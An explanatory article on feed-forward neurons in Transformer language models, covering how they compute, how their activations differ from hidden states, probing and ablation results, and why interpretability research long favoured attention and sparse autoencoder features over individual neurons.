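# Feed-forward neurons in Transformers: what their activations reveal and why they were long under-studied

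## What is a feed-forward neuron, and what does it compute?

A feed-forward neuron is a small computing unit inside a Transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. For each piece of text that the model processes, the neuron computes a single number, its activation. It multiplies a fixed list of numbers by this activation and adds the result to the model's running state. A fairly small current language model has several hundred thousand of these neurons, which together hold most of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, disagree about whether a single neuron does anything that a person could usefully describe. For several years most of them thought it didn't and studied other objects instead, but experiments in 2025 and 2026 reopened the question.

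### The Transformer around the neuron

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original Transformer, built for machine translation, whose vectors had 512 coordinates. Large models now use thousands. Each token's vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention sublayer followed by a feed-forward sublayer.

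Neither sublayer overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + FeedForward(x_mid)

At any depth, then, the vector equals the token's original embedding plus everything that the earlier sublayers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Its value at a given layer and token is the hidden state. (Current models also rescale the vector to a standard size before each sublayer reads it. The formulas below leave this step out, and x stands for the rescaled vector.)

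The units of an attention sublayer, called attention heads, take information from the residual streams of other tokens and add it to the stream of the current one. The feed-forward sublayer processes each position separately with the same weights, so two tokens with identical input vectors get identical outputs, whatever surrounds them. If a neuron responds at the word "capital" only when the sentence has mentioned France, attention must already have carried something about France to that position.

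After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix that yields one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, the model's estimate of how likely each token is to come next.

### The classic sublayer as a sum of neurons

The feed-forward sublayer of Vaswani and colleagues widens the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, applies a nonlinearity and narrows the result to 512 again. The nonlinearity is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without the small constant terms (biases), the formula is

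FeedForward(x) = ReLU(x W₁) W₂

Each of the 2,048 inner numbers belongs to one neuron. A column of the first matrix holds that neuron's input vector k, and the matching row of the second matrix holds its output vector w. The same formula, written out neuron by neuron, becomes

aᵢ = ReLU(kᵢ · x)

FeedForward(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

The dot product kᵢ · x is large when x points in a similar direction to kᵢ. So the input vector determines when the neuron is active, the activation aᵢ determines how much it contributes, and the output vector determines what it contributes. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) use this form in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, calling the input vector the key and the output vector the value.

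A case small enough to work by hand has a residual stream of two coordinates, x = (1, 2), and three neurons:

| Neuron | Input vector k | k · x | Activation | Output vector w | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, −1) | −2 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | (−1, 0.5) | (−3, 1.5) |

The contributions add up to (−3, 2.5), so the residual stream moves from (1, 2) to (−2, 4.5). If x were (1, −2), the activations would be 1, 2 and 0, and the sublayer would add (2, 1). The output vectors are the same in both cases, but the activations that scale them change from token to token.

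The nonlinearity keeps the division into neurons from being arbitrary. Without it, the two matrices would combine into a single matrix, and many different sets of "neurons" would give the same output. ReLU acts on each inner number separately, so the architecture singles out these coordinates, which researchers call a privileged basis.

A neuron's position in its layer and the scale of its activations are both arbitrary. Shuffling the neurons doesn't change the layer's output, as long as each input vector moves together with its output vector. *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers* (Verma, Murray and Duh, 2025) uses this freedom to line up similar neurons from different layers before averaging the layers into one. Similarly, doubling a ReLU neuron's input vector and halving its output vector doubles its activations but leaves its contribution to the output unchanged.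 An activation of 3 in one neuron may therefore matter less than an activation of 0.5 in another, so a fair comparison has to take the length of the output vector into account.

### Gated neurons and their two poles

Most current models use a different inner unit, which goes back to Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. A gated neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector g and an up vector u, and multiplies their results:

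a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The neuron then adds a times w to the residual stream, as before. SiLU, also called Swish, is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It multiplies a number z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so large positive numbers stay almost unchanged and large negative ones become nearly zero. The whole design is called SwiGLU.

Shazeer compared eight versions of the sublayer in one model, with equal parameter counts, on filling in missing stretches of text. At the end of training, the log-perplexity, a measure of error on unseen text, was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GEGLU, a close variant of SwiGLU. Shazeer gives no reason for the gain and credits it to "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood, though it lists SwiGLU as a standard part of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3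 and Kimi K2.

For interpretation the important change is in the sign. A ReLU neuron's activation is zero or positive, so the neuron can add its output vector or do nothing. A gated neuron can also subtract it. With g · x = 2 and u · x = −1.5, SiLU(2) is about 1.76 and the activation is about −2.64. Varying the two signs gives four cases:

| g · x | u · x | SiLU(g · x) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
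| 2 | 1.5 | 1.76 | 2.64 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 1.76 | −2.64 |
| −2 | 1.5 | −0.24 | −0.36 |
| −2 | −1.5 | −0.24 | 0.36 |

SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so a strong activation normally requires a positive g · x. When g · x is positive, the sign of the up vector's dot product with x determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector. Researchers call the two signs of the activation the neuron's poles and often treat them as separate roles, because the texts that produce strong positive activations may have little in common with those that produce strong negative ones.

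Collecting only a neuron's largest positive activations can miss its main function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, and it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector.

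Weak gates can matter as well. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) ran the open model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and recorded how often each neuron fell into each of the four cases. One neuron in the last layer has an output vector close to the direction for the word "again". Its gate and up vectors are similar, so the researchers expected matching signs and mostly positive activations. Instead, 67.7 percent of the activations had an open gate and a negative up result, which meant the neuron was subtracting "again". The strongest of these came mostly before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The clearest pattern appeared in the 17.3 percent of activations where the gate and up results were both negative. In this case the neuron adds "again", and the largest values came where "again" was a likely next word, for instance just after "once". Activations are also positive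 when both results are positive, but the researchers saw no pattern there, and sorting activations by sign alone would have combined these two groups.

Which pole counts as positive is a convention. If u becomes −u and w becomes −w, the activation changes sign, the output vector changes sign, and the product is what it was:

SiLU(g · x) × (−u · x) × (−w) = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x) × w

In the numerical example, the flipped neuron would have an activation of +2.64 and a reversed output vector, so its effect on the rest of the model would be the same. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, use this symmetry to reduce the number of neuron types they have to distinguish. The symmetry does not extend to the gate vector, because SiLU treats positive and negative numbers differently, and ReLU neurons do not have it. Because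 of this symmetry, a statement such as "this neuron fires negatively on legal text" is meaningless unless it also says what the output vector does.

Gating also makes it harder to say which neurons are active. In the 16-layer ReLU model that Geva and colleagues studied, between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input, and the rest contributed nothing. A gated neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold below which they disregard it.

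### How many neurons there are, and how much of the model they hold

In the classic design, if the residual stream has width d, attention uses four d × d matrices in each layer, or 4d² parameters. The feed-forward sublayer usually has 4d neurons, each with two vectors of length d, or 8d² parameters in total. It therefore holds two thirds of the layer's weights. The model in Geva and colleagues' study follows this pattern, with d = 1,024 and 4,096 neurons in each of its 16 layers, or 65,536 neurons in all.

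A gated neuron has three weight vectors instead of the classic two. To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. Later designers have not always cut as much. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, a residual stream of width 4,096, and 14,336 neurons per layer, or 3.5 times that width. In total it has 458,752 neurons, each with 12,288 weights. The largest model in the family, with 405 billion parameters, has 126 layers of 53,248 neurons, or about 6.7 million neurons in total.

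The feed-forward sublayer also holds a larger share of each layer's weights in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the classic design. Its 3.5d neurons have three vectors each, for a total of 10.5d² parameters. Attention has only 2.5d², because groups of four heads share their key and value matrices, which shrinks two of the four attention matrices to a quarter of their size. The feed-forward sublayer therefore holds about four fifths of the layer's weights (10.5/13), or about 5.6 billion parameters over 32 layers.

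Researchers use the word "neuron" for different things, and the number of neurons they report is a quick way to tell which meaning they intend. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Llama-3.1-8B with "4096 neurons per layer". That is the width of the residual stream, so these neurons are coordinates of the hidden state. The model has 14,336 feed-forward neurons per layer.

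### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent large models replace the single feed-forward sublayer with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 does this in most of its layers, according to *LIMINAL* (2025). A neuron inside an expert works as it does in an ordinary gated sublayer. But the router usually multiplies each chosen expert's output by a weight, so the neuron's contribution depends on that weight as well as on its activation.

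A mixture-of-experts model stores more neurons than it uses on any given token. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which figures in much of the recent dispute, the experts chosen for a token contain 4,096 neurons per layer, and an additional shared expert is always on (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). Neurons in the experts that the router did not choose have no activation for that token, which is different from an activation of zero. Researchers who average activations over a large body of text therefore need to state which tokens they include.

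### Measuring what a neuron contributes

Researchers usually test a neuron's importance by ablation. They set its activation to zero, or to its average over many texts, and let the rest of the model run. In the toy case, setting neuron 3 to zero changes what the sublayer adds from (−3, 2.5) to (0, 1). If that neuron's average activation were 2, setting it to the average would give (−2, 2). The choice can therefore affect how important the neuron appears. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use averages in their main experiments and note that zeros, though simpler, may put the model into states it does not normally enter.

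Loss and KL divergence are two recurring measures of the damage from ablation. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text, so lower is better. KL divergence measures how far one next-token distribution Q, such as the one after ablation, is from another distribution P, such as the one before ablation. It is the sum of P(t) × log(P(t)/Q(t)) over all tokens t in the vocabulary.

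The KL divergence and the change in loss can differ. Suppose that a model gives three possible tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and that ablating a neuron changes them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The KL divergence is about 0.085 whichever token comes next. The loss rises by 0.34 if the first token comes next, but falls by 0.41 if the second does. Over a long text these changes partly cancel, so ablating a neuron can alter many predictions and still leave the average loss almost unchanged. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports its main ablation result as a change in loss: zeroing the weakest 92.2 percent of the expert neurons' activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised it by 2.9 percent. This average doesn't show how much the model's predictions changed on individual tokens.

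## How do neuron activations differ from hidden states?

At any layer and token, a researcher can record the hidden state, the neuron activations, or the vector that the feed-forward sublayer adds to the residual stream. These three vectors hold different information, though papers sometimes use one name for two of them. Only the neuron activations have axes that the architecture fixes.

### Three vectors from one layer

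In Llama-3.1-8B, the three compare as follows:

| | Hidden state | Neuron activations | Sublayer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per token and layer | 4,096 | 14,336 | 4,096 |
| Content | The token's embedding plus everything that earlier sublayers added | One number per neuron in this layer | The sum of this layer's neuron contributions |
| Source | All earlier sublayers | The neurons' input vectors, applied to the rescaled hidden state | The activations, multiplied by the output vectors |
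| What uses it | Every later sublayer and the final output matrix | Only the neurons' own output vectors | The residual stream, which absorbs it |
| Axes fixed by the architecture | No | Yes | No |

Each activation belongs to one known neuron, whereas each coordinate of the hidden state is a running total. After 16 of the model's 32 layers, 229,376 neurons and the attention heads could have changed that coordinate, and its value doesn't reveal which of them did.

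Hidden-state coordinates take both signs and are almost never exactly zero, whereas ReLU activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. Gated activations resemble hidden states in both respects, although many of them are small. According to the forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, neurons in Gemma-2-2B exceed the author's activity threshold on 10 to 25 percent of tokens.

The sublayer output is easy to confuse with the activations because both belong to a single layer, but different activations can produce the same output. In the three-neuron example of the previous section, activations of 1, 0 and 3 added (−3, 2.5) to the residual stream. Activations of 0.5, 1 and 4 would have added the same vector, so we can't tell from the vector alone which neurons were active.

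Papers sometimes mix up the names. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) report results for "MLP activations", but their description of the method shows that these are sublayer outputs. The difference can affect results. Arora and colleagues found that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features had used sublayer outputs to represent the neurons, and that switching to activations made the resulting circuits about 100 times smaller.

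### Rotating the residual stream

Sublayers use the residual stream only through dot products with their input vectors, and change it only by adding output vectors. Now take any rotation R and apply it to every token embedding, every input vector, every output vector and every row of the final output matrix. Each hidden state x becomes Rx. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so

(Rk) · (Rx) = k · x

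Every neuron therefore has the same activation as before, the attention heads do the same work, and the model assigns the same probability to every next token. Only the coordinates of the hidden states have changed. (Current models' rescaling step divides by a multiple of the vector's length, which a rotation preserves. If the step also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, one can first move those factors into the weights that read the result.)

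In the earlier example, neuron 3 had the input vector (1, 1) and the hidden state was (1, 2), so their dot product was 3. Rotating both vectors 45 degrees counterclockwise turns the input vector into (0, 1.41) and the hidden state into (−0.71, 2.12). The dot product is still 3, but the hidden state's first coordinate has changed from positive to negative. Suppose this coordinate was positive on French text in the original model. The rotated model might have no coordinate with that property, even though it behaves identically. In 4,096 dimensions a rotation has about 8.4 million independent angles, and the architecture gives no reason to prefer any particular set of angles.

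The same trick fails inside the feed-forward sublayer, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. Suppose that two ReLU neurons have dot products z = (1, −1), and that R is again a 45-degree counterclockwise rotation. The order of the two operations then matters:

ReLU(Rz) = ReLU(1.41, 0) = (1.41, 0)

R ReLU(z) = R(1, 0) = (0.71, 0.71)

Rotating (1.41, 0) back gives (1, −1), which still contains the negative number that ReLU should have removed. The rotated sublayer therefore computes a different function, and counter-rotating the output vectors doesn't restore the original one. In this sense, neurons form a privileged basis and residual coordinates do not.

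As in the previous section, reordering the neurons, rescaling a ReLU neuron or flipping a gated neuron's sign leaves the layer's output unchanged. More generally, so does multiplying a gated neuron's up vector by any non-zero factor and dividing its output vector by the same factor. The gate vector can't be rescaled this way because doubling the input to SiLU doesn't double its output. For example, SiLU(2) is 1.76, but SiLU(4) is 3.93. All of these operations relabel, rescale or flip individual neurons without mixing them. A finding about which texts make a neuron strongly active therefore holds in every equivalent version of the layer, apart from the neuron's number, scale and sign.

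Unlike neuron activations, the coordinates of the sublayer output are as arbitrary as those of the hidden state. The output is a sum of the neurons' output vectors, which rotate along with the residual stream.

### Unusual coordinates in trained models

The rotation argument concerns the architecture, but training can still favour some residual coordinates over others. Tim Dettmers had reported that certain coordinates in large Transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point in a test batch.

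They also devised a test that needs no threshold. If the axes were arbitrary, each feature would point in a random direction and spread thinly over many coordinates. The values within one hidden state should then follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are) of 3. The real hidden states had far higher kurtosis. Randomly rotating the same vectors lowered it to almost exactly 3, so the extreme values depended on the original axes.

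One possible cause of the outliers was the normalisation step. The standard version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the coordinates and scales each one separately, so it depends slightly on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that does not depend on the axes, and the outliers remained. Another possible cause was rounding error in the computer's arithmetic. Rotating all the weights of a trained model changed its loss, which was about 3.02, by less than a different random starting point would. The researchers then trained new models with random rotations inserted between the residual stream and the sublayers. These models learned just as well, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was close to 3.

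The remaining candidate was Adam, the algorithm that updated the weights during training. Adam scales each weight's update by that weight's recent gradients, so its behaviour depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Elhage and colleagues only tentatively attributed the privileged basis to Adam. A later forum post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports them with a direct test. It reports that a 12-million-parameter model trained with plain gradient descent, which lacks this scaling, had no privileged residual basis. The model is tiny, but the result fits the earlier experiments. Some residual coordinates are special in practice, although the model would work equally well if none were.

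Individual residual coordinates can also be useful to a classifier. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, collected hidden states from all 12 layers of the language model BERT and called each of the 9,216 coordinates a neuron. A classifier using only 45 to 62 of them distinguished AI-written from human text with 86.5 to 97.2 percent accuracy, depending on which model had written the AI text. This doesn't establish that the axes themselves matter, because a similar search might find an equally small set after a random rotation of the hidden states.

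A privileged basis does not guarantee that neurons are interpretable. The nonlinearity creates some pressure during training to keep unrelated concepts in separate neurons, because if two concepts share a ReLU neuron and one pushes it below zero, the other is lost. But a model may have more concepts to represent than it has neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) says that a key obstacle to studying networks neuron by neuron is that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. It also says there is little reason to expect features to line up with the axes of the residual stream. The architecture makes it possible for individual neurons to be meaningful, but only experiments can show how many are.

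### What each one is good for

To find out whether a model represents some property, researchers often train a linear probe. They leave the model unchanged, record a vector for each of many labelled examples, and fit a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates that predicts the label. The probe can pick out any direction, so the choice of axes matters little. According to *Undercurrent* (2026), the residual stream has become the standard place to probe. It is a natural choice because the hidden state holds everything the model has accumulated at that token.

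A successful probe shows that information is available in the vector. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out, or where the information came from. The J-lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also can't show where its information came from. It turns a hidden state into a list of words the model is disposed to produce, now or later. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lists describe the hidden state but don't identify the neurons or attention heads that put those words there.

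Neurons are better suited to that second task, because a neuron's activation and output vector together give its exact contribution. *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (Lin, Lin et al., 2024) identified neurons in a speech model that responded specifically to male or to female speakers, then replaced their output vectors with zeros. Removing the "female" neurons raised the error rate in identifying speakers by 18.6 points for women and 4.1 for men. Removing the "male" neurons raised it by 22.4 points for men and 2.2 for women. A probe on the hidden state could have shown that the model represents gender, but not which weights to erase.

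Activations cannot contain information that is absent from the hidden state, because the sublayer computes them from it. But they can make the hidden state's information easier for a linear probe to use. Suppose a property holds when one of two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, is 1 and the other is 0. No weighted sum of the two coordinates separates these cases from (0, 0) and (1, 1). However, the activations of two ReLU neurons with input vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) add up to 1 when the property holds and to 0 when it doesn't. A probe may therefore score better on activations because the information is in a more convenient format. It may also score better because activations have more dimensions than the hidden state.

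### Probing both for the same property

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues made the largest comparison so far in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026). They trained more than 144,000 linear probes on vectors from different points inside each layer. In the image experiments, which paired 15 models with 18 classification datasets, neuron activations gave the best probe for 64.8 percent of the 270 pairs, compared with 5.9 percent for the residual stream at the end of a layer. But the margins were often small. In models with about 300 million parameters, moving the probe from the final hidden state to the final layer's activations raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model family.

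For language models, Odonnat and colleagues recommend the normalised hidden state just before the feed-forward sublayer, 60 percent of the way through the network. On average, this location captured 86 percent of the improvement available from choosing the best location for each task. The advantage of activations in image models is therefore not a general rule.

Two studies of hallucination, in which a model gives a fluent but false answer, compare neurons and hidden states more directly. Both report AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested four models on medical questions, using neurons from one layer at the last token of the prompt. Their hidden-state baseline is SAPLMA,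 an earlier lie-detection method:

| Model | Hidden-state baseline | All neurons in the layer | Best neuron probe | 500 random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.747 | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.807 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.796 | 0.789 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.731 | 0.739 | 0.767 | 0.763 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.792 | 0.815 | 0.863 | 0.859 |

When the probe uses all neurons, it beats the hidden-state baseline by only 0.01 to 0.02. Most of the remaining gain comes from using fewer neurons, and 500 random neurons do nearly as well as the best set. The probe's main input was only the gate half of each activation, SiLU(g · x), although a measure based on the full contribution scored almost the same. When Vankadaru and colleagues altered the selected neurons, the model's output changed little more than when they altered random ones, so a property that is easy to read from neurons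 may not be easy to control through them.

In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) gave neuron probes and hidden-state probes the same number of inputs. They ranked the neurons of three models on one set of factual questions, then trained probes on those neurons for other question sets. Because the neurons came from many layers while each hidden state came from one, they also ran a stricter test. They picked the best layer for the hidden-state probe and excluded neurons from later layers. In this test, the neuron probes scored 0.828, 0.846 and 0.821 for the three models on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, compared with 0.826, 0.836 and 0.818 for the hidden-state probes.

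These differences are small, and the inputs were not activations alone. Derogar Odolou and colleagues subtracted the gate's dot product g · x from each neuron's activation, and that dot product is a linear function of the rescaled hidden state. Random neurons did slightly better than the selected ones on the original question set (0.829, 0.753 and 0.768 against 0.825, 0.738 and 0.753). Selection helped mainly when the probe could use only a few neurons. Both hallucination studies thus suggest that the relevant signal is spread over many neurons. If so, neurons have little advantage over a hidden state for detecting hallucinations.

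Studies that compare hidden states with sublayer outputs, rather than with activations, disagree about which works better for probing. In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) probed 16 language models for whether a set of documents answers a question, fails to answer it, or contains conflicting answers. Probes on hidden states beat probes on sublayer outputs in almost every model. Probes trained by He and colleagues to detect requests for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons consistently did better on attention and feed-forward outputs than on the residual stream.

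The number of layers in each probe may explain the disagreement. Huq and colleagues probed one layer at a time, so a probe on a sublayer's output had no access to what earlier layers had added. In contrast, He and colleagues joined the vectors from all layers into one long input. Successive hidden states largely repeat one another because each includes the previous one, while sublayer outputs give the probe each sublayer's contribution separately.

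## Why were these neurons studied so little for so long?

By 2020, probing hidden states and layer outputs was a standard method, but hardly anyone had examined a Transformer's feed-forward neurons one by one. The reasons changed over time. Until about 2021, researchers concentrated on attention and on whole layers. From about 2022 to 2025, many examined neurons, judged them too mixed in meaning, and turned to features learned by a second network. Researchers stated both reasons in print. Software and storage costs may also have mattered, but the evidence is indirect.

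### The appeal of attention

Attention was the Transformer's novelty. Vaswani and colleagues put it in their title and spent a section arguing for it, but gave the feed-forward sublayer only one short subsection. They suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and their appendix showed heads that seemed to follow the structure of sentences.

An attention weight is easy to display. For each pair of tokens, a head produces a number between 0 and 1, which a researcher can draw as a line between two words. To interpret a neuron's activation of 2.64, the researcher must first collect the texts on which the neuron is active and work out what its output vector does. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) surveys more than 150 studies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It traces the popularity of attention to the idea that an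 attention weight "has a clear meaning", a phrase quoted from Clark and colleagues (2019).

Their section on where BERT holds linguistic knowledge covers layer outputs, attention heads and differences between layers, but has no part on feed-forward neurons. Neurons are also missing from their four suggested directions for further research. The survey may partly reflect its authors' interests, since all three had worked on *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), one of the best-known attention studies. However, Geva and colleagues described the field similarly. They wrote that work on the Transformer had focused on self-attention and on differences between lower and upper layers, while the role of the feed-forward layers, which hold two thirds of the parameters, remained "under-explored".

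Attention soon proved harder to interpret than it looked. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on a set of language-understanding tasks and found that fewer than half of its heads showed a pattern that might carry non-trivial linguistic information. Rogers and colleagues warned that the patterns of individual heads can't fully explain how the model works, because nonlinear transformations follow attention.

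Many researchers responded by refining attention maps, which show how much each token contributes to the vector at every other position. Attention adds up weighted vectors, so its output splits exactly into one part per token. By 2021 researchers could also include the residual connection and the normalisation step. The feed-forward sublayer's output can't be split this way because its activation function is nonlinear. Suppose one token contributes 3 to a ReLU neuron's dot product and another contributes −2. The activation is ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but applying ReLU to each part separately gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) say this difficulty had kept the sublayer out of such maps.

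Kobayashi and colleagues solved this problem with integrated gradients, a method that scales all the contributions up from zero together and adds up the effect of each as they grow. In the example, it assigns 3 and −2 to the two tokens, which sum to the correct total of 1. They then compared attention maps from before and after the feed-forward sublayer, measuring the change as one minus the rank correlation, so 0 means the ranking stayed the same. The average change per layer was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2. The earlier maps had therefore left out a component that alters which tokens matter, although the surrounding residual connections and normalisation steps partly cancel its effect.

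Models perform worse without the feed-forward sublayer, but according to *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026), nobody had previously removed it entirely under controlled conditions. In models of the same depth, removing it raised the loss on unseen text by 0.47 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm), which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 37 percent. With equal training compute instead of equal depth, the gap was 0.26 nats, or about 23 percent. Gerber (2025) observes in *Attention Is Not All You Need* that designers had put significant effort into optimising attention and less into the feed-forward network.

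### Two meanings of "neuron"

Much of the research on "neurons" in language models in these years concerned units other than feed-forward neurons. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues searched translation and language models for the neurons most relevant to a given task, then ablated them to see how performance changed. They defined a neuron as a single dimension of a model's learned vector representations. In 2020 Durrani and colleagues extended this approach to BERT and similar models, again treating the coordinates of each layer's output as neurons. The architecture gives those coordinates no special role, so the results don't carry over to feed-forward neurons. Geva and colleagues group both studies with work that looked for properties of neurons regardless of their position in the model.

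The word "layer" caused a similar problem. Lin and colleagues point out that in layer-wise studies it usually refers to the output of the second feed-forward matrix. A researcher could therefore probe every layer of a model without recording the activations between the two matrices. The double use of "neuron" probably made this gap harder to notice, though nobody has shown this. That double use persists, as in Blicharz and Grunwald's 2026 study of AI-text detection.

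A few researchers did work on the feed-forward sublayer. In 2019 Sukhbaatar and colleagues noted that it resembles attention over a fixed set of stored vectors, and they built a model with the sublayer's parameters moved into the attention layers. The model worked, but Geva and colleagues remark that the experiment revealed little about what an ordinary feed-forward layer does. In their own December 2020 paper, they studied individual neurons directly by asking people to describe the texts that most strongly activated 160 of them. In 2021 Oba and colleagues explored how neuron activations relate to specific phrases, according to Kobayashi and colleagues.

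Lin and colleagues credit Geva's paper with the surge of neuron studies that followed. Researchers then looked for neurons associated with facts, task skills, word positions, particular languages and private information.

### Software and storage

Many researchers ran BERT through Hugging Face's Transformers library, which can return the hidden states and attention weights of every layer but has no option to return the inner activations. To record those, a researcher has to attach a hook, a small function that runs whenever the model reaches a chosen component. This was a minor obstacle, since it takes only a few lines of code. Attention also had ready-made visualisation tools, such as exBERT. These conveniences may have influenced what people studied, but researchers at the time gave other explanations. Rogers and colleagues point to the apparent meaning of attention weights, and Kobayashi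 and colleagues point to the mathematics of the nonlinearity.

Storage is easier to check. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, 3,072 neurons and a hidden state of 768 numbers. Saving everything would require the following:

| Stored quantity, all layers | Numbers per token |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 9,216 |
| Neuron activations | 36,864 |
| Attention weights, text of 128 tokens | 18,432 |
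| Attention weights, text of 512 tokens | 73,728 |

Activations take up four times as much space as hidden states, which is a plausible reason to prefer hidden states in a large probing study. But storage can't explain why researchers preferred to study attention. Each token has one weight per head for every token in the text, so attention weights take up more space than activations once a text is longer than 256 tokens.

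Researchers also don't have to save every activation. Geva and colleagues went through a training set of over 100 million tokens and retrieved only the texts with the highest activations for each neuron they examined. Saving all the activations of a current model takes a lot of storage. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 per token, which at two bytes each take up about 0.9 megabytes, or 0.9 terabytes for a million tokens.

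### From neurons to learned features

Researchers had studied neurons in image models for longer. Tigges and colleagues date this work to 2012 and say that early studies found neurons closely aligned with recognisable concepts. Other studies found exceptions, including the best-known one, a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) discussed such polysemantic neurons, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) developed the leading explanation for them, superposition.

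The decisive year for language models was 2023. In May, OpenAI published *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, which used one model to write descriptions of another model's neurons. By its most generous measure, about 1.7 percent of the neurons were interpretable. In September, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* proposed studying sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. In October, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* argued for the same replacement, using a small one-layer model. A human rater scored that model's neurons for interpretability from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

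*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, gives both of these scores. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI project. According to the essay, the field began by studying networks directly, then fell back on training second models because the networks seemed hopelessly tangled. Cammarata now believes the field misread the evidence, which could bias the account.

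But researchers were giving the same reasons while learned features were still dominant. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with 29 authors from across the field, calls it "naive" to divide a network into neurons, attention heads or layers. It cites polysemantic neurons as the reason and presents sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, as an alternative. It also lists the weak theoretical foundations of current decomposition methods as an open problem, so confidence in sparse dictionary learning was limited even then.

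Shone and Dunlap list two objections besides polysemanticity. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Some computations, such as recalling a fact, seemed to be spread over many neurons. Automated descriptions of neurons raised further doubts, since they often fitted poorly and changed with the set of texts researchers used.

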